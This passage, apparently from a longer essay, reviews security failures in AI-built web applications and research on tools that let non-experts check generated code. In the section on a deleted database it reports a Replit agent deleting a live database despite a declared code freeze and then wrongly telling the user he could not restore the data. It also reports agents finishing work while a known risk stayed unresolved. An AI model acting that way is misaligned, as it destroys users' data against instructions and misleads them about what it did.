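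Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases. In this arrangement, a visitor's browser sends requests directly to the database, along with a key that identifies the site. Every visitor's browser receives the key, so it isn't secret. Row-level security has to protect the data, using rules inside the database that control access to each record. Moltbook's database lacked these rules, so anyone with the key could access all the data.

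The repair took four rounds over just under three hours, and the site's maintainer learned of each gap from Wiz. The first round closed the tables that held the tokens and the owners' email addresses, and the second closed the private messages. Wiz then found that strangers could still edit posts. After the maintainer fixed that, Wiz found more open tables, one of which held over 29,000 email addresses of people who had signed up for a new product.

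Wiz sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing such faults, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently, and 404 Media reported it. Wiz deleted the data it had collected but does not say whether anyone else had copied it.

### A vulnerability that the supplier disputes

Websites made with Lovable, a Swedish service for people without technical training, had the same weakness a year earlier. Lovable connected its customers' sites to Supabase databases, many of which had missing or inadequate access rules. Palmer (2025), in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, describes a scan of 1,645 projects from a showcase of Lovable sites. In 170 of them (10.3%), strangers could retrieve data that the rules should have protected, including names, phone numbers and payment details. The scan covered only home pages, so it probably missed some exposures,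 and showcase projects may not be typical. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable.

The number in his title refers to an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, marks the flaw as disputed. Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application. Microsoft's first response to the Power Apps exposure was similar.

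Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, reports that in April Lovable called websites built with its service "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", but suggested a human security review for sensitive data. Customers without technical training can't do such a review themselves, and may not know that their data counts as sensitive. When the vulnerability became public, Lovable said it was not yet where it wanted to be on security.

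Lovable had by then added a security scan, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a database had any access rules, not whether they were the right ones. A rule that let every logged-in member of the rowing club read every balance would pass. The treasurer would be worse off in one respect, because she would have a reason to think her page was safe.

Exposures of this kind continued. According to the OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026), researchers at RedAccess found more than 5,000 web applications, built with Lovable, Replit and similar tools, that exposed sensitive personal or company data. Non-experts had made many of them. The OECD's summary doesn't give the number of applications examined, so the rate of exposure can't be calculated from it.

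### A written order and a deleted database

In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application with the agent before he declared a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr's account, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself (Fortune, 2025).

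The freeze existed only as text in a conversation. An AI system usually follows such instructions when it generates its next action, but the text does not block an action that violates them. Replit's agent still had permission to change the live database during the freeze, so its delete command ran. Without that permission, the command would have failed regardless of the instructions in the conversation.

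Lemkin's team foresaw that the agent might make unwanted changes and stated that danger very clearly. But the experimental and live versions shared a database, which the team had not thought to ask about. Professional developers routinely give each version its own database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate the databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, which holds the live data. This replaces an instruction with an enforced limit, though the agent can still affect live data indirectly. If the agent has changed the structure of the test database, Replit makes the same changes to the live one when the user publishes a new version. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who doesn't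 understand the question could still approve a change that deletes data. For example, Replit warns that the data in a renamed column will be lost if the user doesn't confirm that the change is a rename.

### An audit of 200 applications

News reports cover striking incidents, so they can't show how often AI-built applications are insecure. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) provide the best evidence in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces left by two tools, Lovable and Claude Code, and found 74,800 projects. They removed those that were very small, very large, poorly documented or not really applications. From the rest, they kept the 9,041 projects that an AI system had started and in which it had written at least 90% of the code and made at least 90% of the recorded changes.

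Nearly all of these (96%) were web applications. They were larger than "throwaway weekend projects". The median application had 8,254 lines of code in 100 files, and its recorded changes spanned just over eight days. Few people could have reviewed that much code in that time, even if they had known how.

Deng and colleagues found 984 web applications running on the public internet and audited a random sample of 200. AI systems searched the code for vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers checked what remained after filtering, accepting a vulnerability only if both agreed that someone could exploit it. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications (91%) had at least one. The typical affected application had six. The researchers rated 66% of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity and 9% low.

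The most common fault was broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications. This is the kind of fault the treasurer could not see on her own screen. Just over half were open to injection, in which text typed by a visitor runs as a command or as part of a page. Slightly fewer had faults in how they checked who a visitor was.

Applications with up to 5,000 lines of code had about two vulnerabilities each, compared with twelve in those with more than 20,000 lines. However, the smaller applications had almost four times as many vulnerabilities per thousand lines.

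These figures describe open-source applications built with two tools, and the researchers found a similar pattern when they looked at each tool separately. Nobody knows how expert the builders were. Claude Code began as a command-line tool, and programmers are more comfortable with the command line than most people, so professionals who chose not to read the code may have built many of the applications. If so, the 91% figure does not measure how non-experts do.

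Deng and colleagues also had no matched group of applications written by people. They print their own figures beside industry figures in which broken access control affected only 3.74% of applications, but they warn against comparing the two because the data and methods differ so much. Two other studies come closer to a comparison with human programmers, but they don't settle the question.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 186 tasks from real open-source projects. One agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks but secure code for only 11.8%. However, the researchers had chosen tasks in which human programmers had also introduced a vulnerability, so the original programmers would in effect score zero for security. The model is also well over a year old.

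In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI-written versions of the same functions. In Python and Java, a scanning program reported more security problems in the AI-written code, and more severe ones. In C, the human-written code had more of the severe problems. But decisions about who may see which data usually involve many functions, so it is unknown whether a professional team would have done better than 91% on the same 200 applications. A team with time for review would probably have removed many of the vulnerabilities.

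### Where the vulnerabilities came from

Two of the researchers examined the code, change history and programmers' comments for each vulnerability, and sorted the causes into eight groups.

| Cause | Vulnerabilities | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code broke a security rule that nobody had stated | 658 | 55.5% | Text from outside went onto a page without a safety check |
| The design suited a demonstration | 174 | 14.7% | The application disguised secret tokens instead of encrypting them |
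| A protection covered only part of the program | 110 | 9.3% | A new permission check did not apply to 11 older functions |
| A repair weakened security | 100 | 8.4% | A hidden login got round an error in the real one |
| The program relied on the user for a security step | 72 | 6.1% | The user published a backup that contained personal data |
| A temporary gap stayed open | 50 | 4.2% | The login did not check passwords |
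| The AI system relied on an invented technical fact | 13 | 1.1% | The encryption used a function that does not exist |
| The instructions were insecure | 9 | 0.8% | A project file called for hiding a secret key with a simple letter-shift cipher |

Any security specialist would take most of the unstated rules for granted. For example, an application should scramble passwords before storing them, and it should check a visitor's permissions on the server, where the visitor can't tamper with the check. Breaking such a rule seldom changes what the user sees. Miller's students also left out steps that seemed too obvious to write, but they could have supplied them if asked, whereas someone who has never heard of scrambling passwords can't supply that rule.

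The 55.5% figure depends partly on inference. Deng and colleagues worked mainly from the code and its history, which do not usually include a builder's conversation with an AI tool. If someone asked for a permission check and the agent failed to write it, the result might look the same as if nobody had asked. The 0.8% figure is a minimum, as the researchers point out, because they could count an insecure instruction only when it remained in the project's files or comments. The gap between 658 and 9 is so wide that the overall pattern would probably hold even if many cases were misclassified.

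Several of the smaller groups arise because builders judge a program by running it. A hidden login makes an error message disappear, and a login that doesn't check passwords lets the builder in every time. If she pastes the error into the tool and accepts whatever makes it go away, as Karpathy described doing, both will look like successes. The builder who published the backup had a different problem, because the agent's code relied on him keeping the file out of the public project, which an experienced developer would probably have done without thinking.

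### Running the same requests again

Deng and colleagues then tested whether a different request, tool or model would have prevented the vulnerabilities. They picked 70 that they could reproduce, covering every cause except invented facts. For each, they restored the project to its state before the vulnerability appeared, asked an agent for the same feature and checked by hand whether the same or a similar vulnerability returned.

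The standard set-up gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, a short request worded as a non-expert might word it. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing. None of the requests mentioned the relevant security rule. Three attempts at each combination made 1,680 runs, or 210 for each set-up.

| Set-up | Runs in which the vulnerability returned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Short request plus "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
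| Short request, agent with an added security skill | 25 | 11.9% |
| Short request plus "write well-structured code" | 48 | 22.9% |
| Short request plus "review your changes" | 50 | 23.8% |
| Short request (standard) | 54 | 25.7% |
| Short request, stronger model | 55 | 26.2% |
| Short request, weaker model | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

A skill, a file of ready-made instructions that the user installs once, worked about as well as adding the phrase "ready for production" to the request, which anybody can do. The phrase names no security rule, yet faults from unstated rules recurred in only 4 of 66 runs with it, compared with 16 with the standard request. The model must therefore already have been able to apply most of these rules. Presumably the short request alone gave too little indication that strangers would use the application.

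Even the standard request avoided the vulnerability in about three-quarters of runs, so Wiz's earlier statement that AI tools do not yet reason about access controls on a developer's behalf now seems too strong. The tools often do this, but the user can't tell when they haven't.

The stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than Terra, though both did much better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. Newer models may have improved on this. The small differences in the middle of the table could easily be due to chance.

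These percentages are best used to compare the set-ups, not to estimate how often an ordinary request will produce a vulnerability. The researchers chose tasks in which an AI system had already gone wrong once, which are presumably harder than average. They also checked only for the original fault, so a run that avoided it may have introduced another.

A low risk per change can still leave most applications with a vulnerability, just as a low error rate per cell leaves most spreadsheets with an error. Suppose each change to an application had a 5% chance of introducing a vulnerability, independently of the others. After 25 changes, the chance of at least one vulnerability would be 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. Nearly two-thirds of the 9,041 applications had at least 25 recorded changes.

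### Why more detail made things worse

The result for detailed requests is surprising because people usually fix an underspecified request by adding detail. The detailed version was meant to resemble a professional's request, but it did worse than the short one for all seven causes in the experiment.

Deng and colleagues concluded from records of the agent's work that it followed the detailed instructions more literally, which left less room for its own judgment about security. A list of technical steps settles many of the decisions about how to build a feature that a short request leaves to the agent. If the list omits a permission check, the agent may treat it as a complete plan and omit the check too. Technical instructions for rebuilding a feature may also have steered the agent back towards the original design, including its fault. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

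Explaining how to build something does not replace specifying what must not happen. A non-expert trying to be careful might ask a chatbot to turn her one-sentence request into a technical plan, then give that plan to a coding agent. But the researchers advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

Adding security requirements to a request can reduce the number of possible problems that scanning programs report. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, wrote descriptions of 100 web applications and had two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, build each one twice. One version of the request included a paragraph of security requirements, such as protecting passwords and making sure that users could act only on their own data. Scanning programs reported an average of 13.5 possible problems per application with the paragraph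 and 20.1 without it. The reduction was about the same for both agents.

The treasurer could copy this paragraph without understanding it, but adding it doubled the number of packages (ready-made software written by other people) that the applications relied on, and some of these had known vulnerabilities. Serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, while serious warnings about the agents' own code fell from 103 to 54. Andročec could compare 38 applications whose descriptions mentioned no users, and with the paragraph, 36 of them included software for logins or sessions. Even without it, 17 did, so the treasurer's unrequested login screen was not unusual.

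Scanners mostly detect standard omissions, such as a missing security setting, and Andročec did not confirm that anyone could exploit the problems they reported. A scanner also cannot detect that member 17 is wrongly allowed to see member 18's balance. The experiment therefore supports adding the paragraph, but provides little evidence about whether it would have fixed the treasurer's problem.

### The same request, different results

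In 123 of the 560 combinations of task and set-up (22%), the agent introduced the vulnerability in at least one of three runs and avoided it in at least one other, even though all three had the same starting point and wording. Someone who gets a safe page from a request therefore can't assume that the same request will produce a safe page for another person.

If every run had carried the overall risk of 25.8%, about 57% of the combinations would have had mixed results, far more than actually did. The risk must therefore have varied a great deal between combinations, with some tasks going wrong nearly every time and others hardly ever. Half of the 70 vulnerabilities recurred in at least three of the eight set-ups.

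In 90 of the 434 runs in which the vulnerability returned (21%), the agent acknowledged the risk in its own record of its work but went ahead, often leaving a warning, a recommendation or a comment in the code. A programmer who reviews the code might act on such a comment. Someone who never opens the code won't see it, and may not understand a warning in the chat well enough to know that the work is unfinished. Deng and colleagues suggest that an unresolved risk should stop the agent from finishing the task.

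### AI systems as security checkers

The audit of the 200 applications is evidence of how well AI can check AI-written code. Each application received four separate reviews from two AI agents, which used models from two companies and reviewed it once with each of two sets of security instructions. When Deng and colleagues tested the method on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice application, it found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities. Two outside specialists also examined 20 of the projects without seeing the AI reports and found nothing that the AI systems had missed.

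The AI systems also reported many vulnerabilities that could not be confirmed. They produced 11,150 reports, or about 56 for each application. Merging the many duplicates and removing faults that people had introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another AI agent tried to show that each one was exploitable, which cut the number to 1,287. The two researchers then rejected 101 of those, leaving 56% of the 2,125 candidates as confirmed vulnerabilities. AI did most of the filtering and may have rejected some real vulnerabilities, because the researchers reviewed only what it passed on.

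A non-expert with 56 reports about her website would have no good way to do the last step. She could ask an agent to fix everything reported, and this might work well, since an unnecessary precaution usually does little harm. But some fixes would change how the site behaves, and she would have to notice if one of them locked out people who should have access.

The audit succeeded, but "review your changes" hardly helped in the replay experiment. Faults from unstated rules returned in 16 of 66 runs with that instruction and in 16 without it. The likely reason is that the phrase doesn't tell the agent what to look for. An agent that compares its work with the user's request will find that they match, because the request didn't mention the rule. The auditing agents had detailed security instructions, and finding vulnerabilities was their only task.

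A high score on a practice application may also overstate an AI reviewer's ability. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on real vulnerabilities that Airbnb, the researchers' employer, had already found and fixed. In one test, the models reviewed the change that had introduced the vulnerability, and in the other, they audited the code as it stood just before the fix.

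| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when auditing the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 | 30 of 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 | 35 of 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 | 18 of 49 |

All three models have newer successors, and the samples are too small to rank them with much confidence. The instructions for reviewing changes also told the models to leave out doubtful findings, to avoid annoying programmers with false alarms. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 reported nothing and opened no files beyond the change itself. It found twice the share of vulnerabilities when instructed to do a full audit. The study measured only how many known vulnerabilities the models found, not how many of their other reports were wrong.

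Many of Airbnb's vulnerabilities involved permissions in the company's own systems. In one case, Sonnet identified the faulty code but described it as unconventional programming. GPT-5.5 found that anyone could use it to act on behalf of any user without logging in. Practice applications contain more of the standard faults, which probably explains much of the difference between 96% and these results.

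A reviewer may also share the writer's weaknesses. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human reviewers with AI agents, but acknowledges that if one family of models both writes and reviews code, it may miss the faults it tends to produce. Using several models should reduce this risk. Deng and colleagues used several partly because Claude Code had written many of the applications it was auditing.

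The treasurer could do something similar by giving her page to an agent from another company and asking for a security audit. The agent would probably detect a missing check on whose balance a member may read. But suppose the page lets the club captain see everybody's debts because the first agent gave all committee members the same access as the treasurer. The permission check exists and works, so the second agent has no fault to report unless somebody has told it that the captain isn't supposed to see them.

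## Systems that give users something they can check

The treasurer would object to the captain seeing everybody's debts, but only if something showed her that the page allows it. Several research groups have built tools that give the user something to check between the request and the code. Some show examples of what the program would do, and others describe the program in words. With the most ambitious tools, the user approves a precise statement of what the program must do, and a computer can then check the code against it.

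### Questions about examples

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a simple but ambiguous request to remove the duplicates from a list of numbers. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. A club secretary merging two mailing lists wants the first, so that everybody gets one letter, while someone looking for people who are on only one of the lists wants the second.

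Each user can tell which program she has from one example with a repeated number, without reading code. The hard part is thinking of that example, because the two programs give the same output for every list without repeats.

TiCoder, a system described in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), looks for such examples automatically. For each request, an AI model writes many candidate programs and a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a possible output. TiCoder runs every candidate on every test and, for each test, counts how many candidates pass and how many fail. The test's score is the smaller count divided by the larger, so an even split scores 1 and full agreement scores 0. The user sees the highest-scoring test and says whether its output is right. TiCoder then discards the candidates that contradict the answer, and can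 repeat the process with another test.

Suppose the model writes ten programs for "remove duplicates". Six keep one copy of each number, and one of those six also sorts the result. The other four remove every copy of any number that repeats.

| Test | Programs that pass | Programs that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3] | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| [3, 1, 3] gives [1, 3] | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
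| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 2, 3, 4] | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

TiCoder would show the user a test that uses the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], then discard four programs if she approves it or six if she rejects it. If she approves it, a second test using [3, 1, 3] could establish whether the numbers should stay in their original order. TiCoder also keeps the approved tests so she can rerun them whenever the program changes.

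A yes works much like a tick in the Oregon State spreadsheets, but TiCoder chooses cases where the answer rules out some candidate programs. If some candidates for the treasurer's late charge applied it from day 30 and others from day 31, TiCoder could ask her about a member exactly 30 days late.

Fifteen programmers tried the system. Lahiri, who helped build it, describes them as professional developers, but nine came from universities. Each did three short tasks, with a different version of the tool each time. They had to pick the one correct program out of five or say that none was correct. The four incorrect programs contained mistakes made by GPT-3.5. The programmers' judgments were right 40% of the time without tests to review, and 84% of the time when the tool first showed them two tests to accept or reject. With the tests, they also found the work less demanding, and it took them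 no longer.

The remaining version asked people to supply the output themselves, and 64% of those judgments were right, not a statistically significant improvement on 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as a proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that if the tool had proposed 3, some people might have accepted that too. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

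The 84% does not show how non-experts would do, because three or four programs usually remained after the questions, and participants chose among them by reading or running the code. The researchers had also picked tests they knew would expose one or two of the wrong programs.

In larger trials, a computer answered each question in place of a person by running the correct solution. On 427 short Python exercises, the share that GPT-4-turbo got right rose from 70% to 81% after one answer and to 83% after five. Fakhoury and colleagues treat these gains as an upper limit because real users make mistakes.

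The method also depends on the candidates disagreeing. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, asked six AI models for a program in Ansible, a language for managing remote computers, that copies a file from one location to another. They meant both locations to be on the remote computer, but all six models wrote programs that copied the file from the user's own machine to the remote one. When every candidate shares a misreading, no test can separate them. If all the programs for the treasurer's page let any logged-in member read any balance, TiCoder would be unlikely to ask her about it.

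### Restating the program in words

A description can reveal a choice that every candidate shares, but the user still has to notice it. The business professionals in Virk and Liu's study missed many flaws when reading free-form explanations, even though the explanations were accurate. In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) tested a stricter kind of description, which they call a grounded utterance. Their spreadsheet tool uses fixed rules to describe the code in a few short steps, which the user can edit and send back as a request.

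In their main example, a journalist has a spreadsheet of astronauts, with each person's total hours in space and a list of missions. She asks for the average mission length. The code, which she doesn't see, divides the hours by the number of times "STS", the label for Space Shuttle flights, appears in the list. An astronaut who never flew on the shuttle gets an empty cell, which is a visible sign of the error. But Joseph Acaba, who had made one shuttle flight and one trip to the International Space Station, gets 3,307 hours, which looks plausible even though the correct average is 1,653.5 hours.

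In both cases, the problem is visible in the restatement, because one step divides the hours by the count of "STS". The journalist doesn't need to know any Python to see that this is the wrong thing to count. She changes the step to count the commas in the list and add one, then runs it again.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea by giving 12 people this tool and another 12 a version with general help on wording requests, such as a reminder to break the task into steps. Everyone in both groups finished all three tasks, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. Restatements could not have improved the completion rate, which was already 100% without them.

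The restatements did change how people worked. One task was to find houses that met three conditions, and the model often checked only one or two. People who saw restatements were more likely to recognise this as a partial answer and build on it, while the others tended to discard it. Another task asked how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, and the model sometimes counted the games played there. One participant saw "Host City" in the restatement and immediately realised that the model should be looking at the "Winner" column.

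Only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, and seven more had limited experience. Liu and colleagues thought restatements were especially useful to the least experienced, but based this on a few people's comments. Their tool relied on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. When the researchers sent restatements back unchanged, the new program gave the same output only about 85% of the time.

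A restatement can also be accurate and sound right even when the program is wrong. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an analyst who asks for a column of people's initials. According to the restatement, the program joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names, which seems to be what she wanted. But if someone has no middle name, the program leaves the whole cell empty, and in a long table she might never scroll far enough to see an empty cell.

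Their tool, ColDeco, sorts the rows into groups that the program treats differently, then shows one row from each group and the size of the group. In this example, the analyst sees one row that stands for nine people and another that stands for two. She can also split the calculation into helper columns, which show the intermediate results:

| Name | First and middle initials | Last initial | Final result |
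|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Michael Fleming | CM | F | CMF |
| William Smith | Empty | S | Empty |

William Smith's last initial is correct, so the fault must come from joining the first and middle initials.

Twenty-four spreadsheet users with varying expertise tried ColDeco on several faulty and correct programs. Ferdowsi and colleagues report that the users could find faults and liked the tool's features best in combination. The users also wanted a clearer explanation of how the tool chose which rows to show.

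ColDeco chooses which rows to show by sorting them into coarse groups, based on whether each value is missing, empty, true or positive, or belongs to a small set of categories. In the treasurer's spreadsheet, it would probably group a member who is exactly 30 days late with the others who owe no late charge, and might show her one of the others instead. If no member is exactly 30 days late, it has no such row to show.

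### A readable version of the whole program

Short restatements work for a single spreadsheet column but are not enough for a longer program. In 1984 Donald Knuth proposed literate programming, in which programmers write programs mainly for people to read, with explanations placed among the code. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) take code that an AI model has already written and translate it into structured English, which they call documentation.

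Fixed rules translate most of the code, including conditions, loops and arithmetic. An AI model words only the parts that the rules would leave unreadable, such as calls to ready-made Python functions. Because the rules translate every condition, a faulty one will appear in the translation, whereas an ordinary AI summary can leave it out.

Before testing the system, the researchers studied which bugs such documentation could reveal. They gave 148 difficult programming tasks to two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and translated the resulting code into English. Two experienced programmers judged that a reader could recognise 156 of DeepSeek's 191 bugs (81.7%) and 169 of Opus's 203 (83.3%) in the English version. For most of these, a reader needed only the faulty line and a few lines around it. The rest mainly involved details of Python, such as a function that doesn't quite do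 what its name suggests.

Underspecification was the most common cause of the visible bugs, at 43.6% for one model and 46.7% for the other. For example, a program might filter out records that the user wanted to keep. Fixing these bugs requires deciding what the program should do, which a user may be able to do without programming skill.

But the people who judged the bugs visible were programmers who had already seen the failed tests and error messages. A non-expert would have to find the same lines without knowing that anything was wrong. The tasks' hidden tests were also used to represent what a user wanted, but they sometimes required things that few users would care about. One task was to record deleted files in a log, and the test failed any program that didn't use a particular Python tool to write the log.

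In Yuan and colleagues' system, an AI model matches each requirement in the request to lines of the documentation and looks for mismatches, so users don't have to read the documentation from beginning to end. A requirement with no matching line may mean that the program lacks a step, and a line with no matching requirement may describe a step the user didn't want. Matched lines can still differ in detail. If the user asks to combine two numbers and the program averages them, the system highlights the line and prompts her to say whether she wants an average. She can accept a suggested correction, keep the line or explain what she meant. The system then revises the code and repeats the process, and automated tools check the details of Python that she can't judge.

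For the treasurer's page, the documentation might include the line "If the visitor is logged in, show the balance of the member whose number is in the address." Her own screen never showed her this rule. She could work out from it that the visitor doesn't have to be that member, but only if she noticed that a condition was missing. The system might display a question about the missing condition, but only if the AI model checked for it without any mention of it in her request or the program. Yuan and colleagues tested Python exercises and financial programs, not websites with logins.

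### Simulated users, real users and 86 questions

With this system, the share of tasks solved rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the type of task. It did better on general programming tasks than three other systems that consult the user, including TiCoder.

In these tests, which covered 1,140 general tasks and 30 tasks based on finance papers, an AI model played the user, and the researchers gave it the correct solution. It could only answer the system's questions, not point out other faults, but it could look up what the program was supposed to do. A real user would have to work out each answer, and might be considering the question for the first time. The percentages therefore show what the questions can achieve when the user answers them well.

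To check how realistic the simulated answers were, Yuan and colleagues had three people rate them alongside real users' answers. For correctness, agreement between simulated and real users' answers was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.72 among real users' answers. This is reassuring, but it covers only the eight tasks that real users also attempted.

Eight people, four with little programming experience, took part in the main study with real users. Each person worked on all eight tasks, two with each of the four systems. They rated the documentation system highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident about using it. The participants' success rate fell between those of the users simulated with the two models. The documentation system slowed people down on short tasks but was a better use of their time on longer ones.

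The researchers don't report separate results for the four inexperienced participants, so the study doesn't show whether they did as well as the programmers. Even separate results would cover only eight attempts with each system.

The number of questions is another problem. With GPT-5.4, the system presented about nine questions per task on general programming but 86 on the finance tasks, or roughly one for every four lines of code. About 55% of these 86 led to a change, so a user would answer around 39 questions that changed nothing. At one minute per question, the review would take nearly an hour and a half. Using DeepSeek instead cut the number to 12 but left more mismatches undiscovered.

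Someone who got tired and started accepting every suggestion would probably approve some mistakes. But many of the finance questions depend more on finance than on programming. A typical mistake is to test an investment strategy with information that nobody had at the time. An analyst who has never written a program might answer a question about that better than most programmers.

### What a proof can and cannot establish

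People can read structured English, but a formal specification is precise enough for a computer to check code against it. Lahiri calls turning what a user wants into such checkable statements "intent formalization". The simplest statements are tests like TiCoder's. Conditions that the computer checks every time the program runs cover more cases, and logical statements allow a proof that covers every permitted input. The most complete specifications, written in specialised languages, can be used to generate the program itself. 3DGen used such a language to produce provably correct code for reading 20 standard network data formats. It worked from published technical standards, so somebody had already written down in detail what the code should do.

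For the version of "remove duplicates" that drops every repeated number, Lahiri gives two conditions:

- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result.

These two conditions apply to all lists, whereas a test applies to one. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], they correctly allow [1, 3, 4] and rule out [1, 2, 3, 4]. But they also allow [4, 3, 1, 1], because neither condition limits how often a number may appear in the result or the order of the numbers. A program could therefore come with a valid proof that it meets both conditions and still return a list with duplicates.

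Experts overlook gaps like this too. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. A program that always returns an empty list meets both requirements. An automated check found the gap by testing whether the specification would reject wrong outputs.

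Councilman and colleagues explain the limits of proof using two sets of programs. U contains the programs that would satisfy the user, and S contains those that meet the specification. A proof shows that a program belongs to S. If the specification is correct but incomplete, S contains all of U plus other programs, so the user might reject a program that has been proven to meet the specification. If the specification is wrong, S may contain none of the programs she wants. Only the user knows what she would accept, so no computer can directly test whether a program belongs to U or whether the specification matches what she wants. This is why both Lahiri and Councilman's group conclude that the user has to confirm the specification.

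Councilman and colleagues tried to give users who can't program something they can check. Their system, Astrogator, checks Ansible programs against a "formal query" written in a restricted form of English. A query for copying a file has to state whether each location is on the remote computer or on the controller, the machine that runs Ansible, so the user could see if the copy would start from the wrong machine. The user doesn't need to know technical details such as the name of a software package on each operating system, because Astrogator looks these up.

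Astrogator can also identify choices that the query left open. For example, a program that needs the version-control tool Git may install it first or rely on it being installed already. Astrogator is designed to have the user confirm such choices, so she doesn't have to foresee them all when she approves the query.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These percentages measure how well it compares code with a query, not whether a non-expert would understand the query or notice a wrong one. Councilman and colleagues expect AI models to write the queries from users' requests, but they have not built that part.

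If an AI model writes the specification and nobody confirms it, a proof can be misleading. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, gave four models 400 tasks in four programming languages. For each task, the model wrote a specification and then a program to meet it. On average, 71.0% of the programs passed the proof check, but only 44.1% both passed and had a specification that covered the full requirement. The specification left something out in nearly four out of ten proven programs. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, met both conditions in 60.3% of tasks, and in 65.5% with extra steps for listing requirements and repairing code.

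The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because Qian and colleagues compared each specification with their own list of requirements and gave no credit for parts their software couldn't interpret. But repairing the code did not make up for a weak specification. When DeepSeek V3.2 used error messages from the proof check to repair its C programs, the number that passed rose from 34 to 60 out of 100, but the number that also covered the full requirement rose only from 8 to 11.

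Better specifications can also make programs harder to prove correct. When the model Kimi-K2.7-Code used a more careful method to write its specifications in Rust, they covered 76% of the requirements instead of 70%, but the number of programs that passed the proof check fell from 91 to 60. A developer who judged AI systems only by how many proofs succeed might therefore choose those that write weaker specifications.

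Tests of older models produced much lower scores. In Yang, Li and colleagues' *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), 1% to 28% of AI-written specifications passed, depending on the model. A specification passed only if AI-written proofs showed that it accepted every correct example. Even the best model could produce such proofs for only 50 of 164 specifications written by human experts (30%), so the low scores partly reflect how hard the proofs were.

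Suppose the treasurer's page came with a proof that it follows this rule: members can read only their own balance, except that committee members can read every balance. The proof would be valid even though the page shows everybody's debts to the captain. To object, the treasurer would only need to read the rule and remember that the captain is on the committee, without having to understand the proof.
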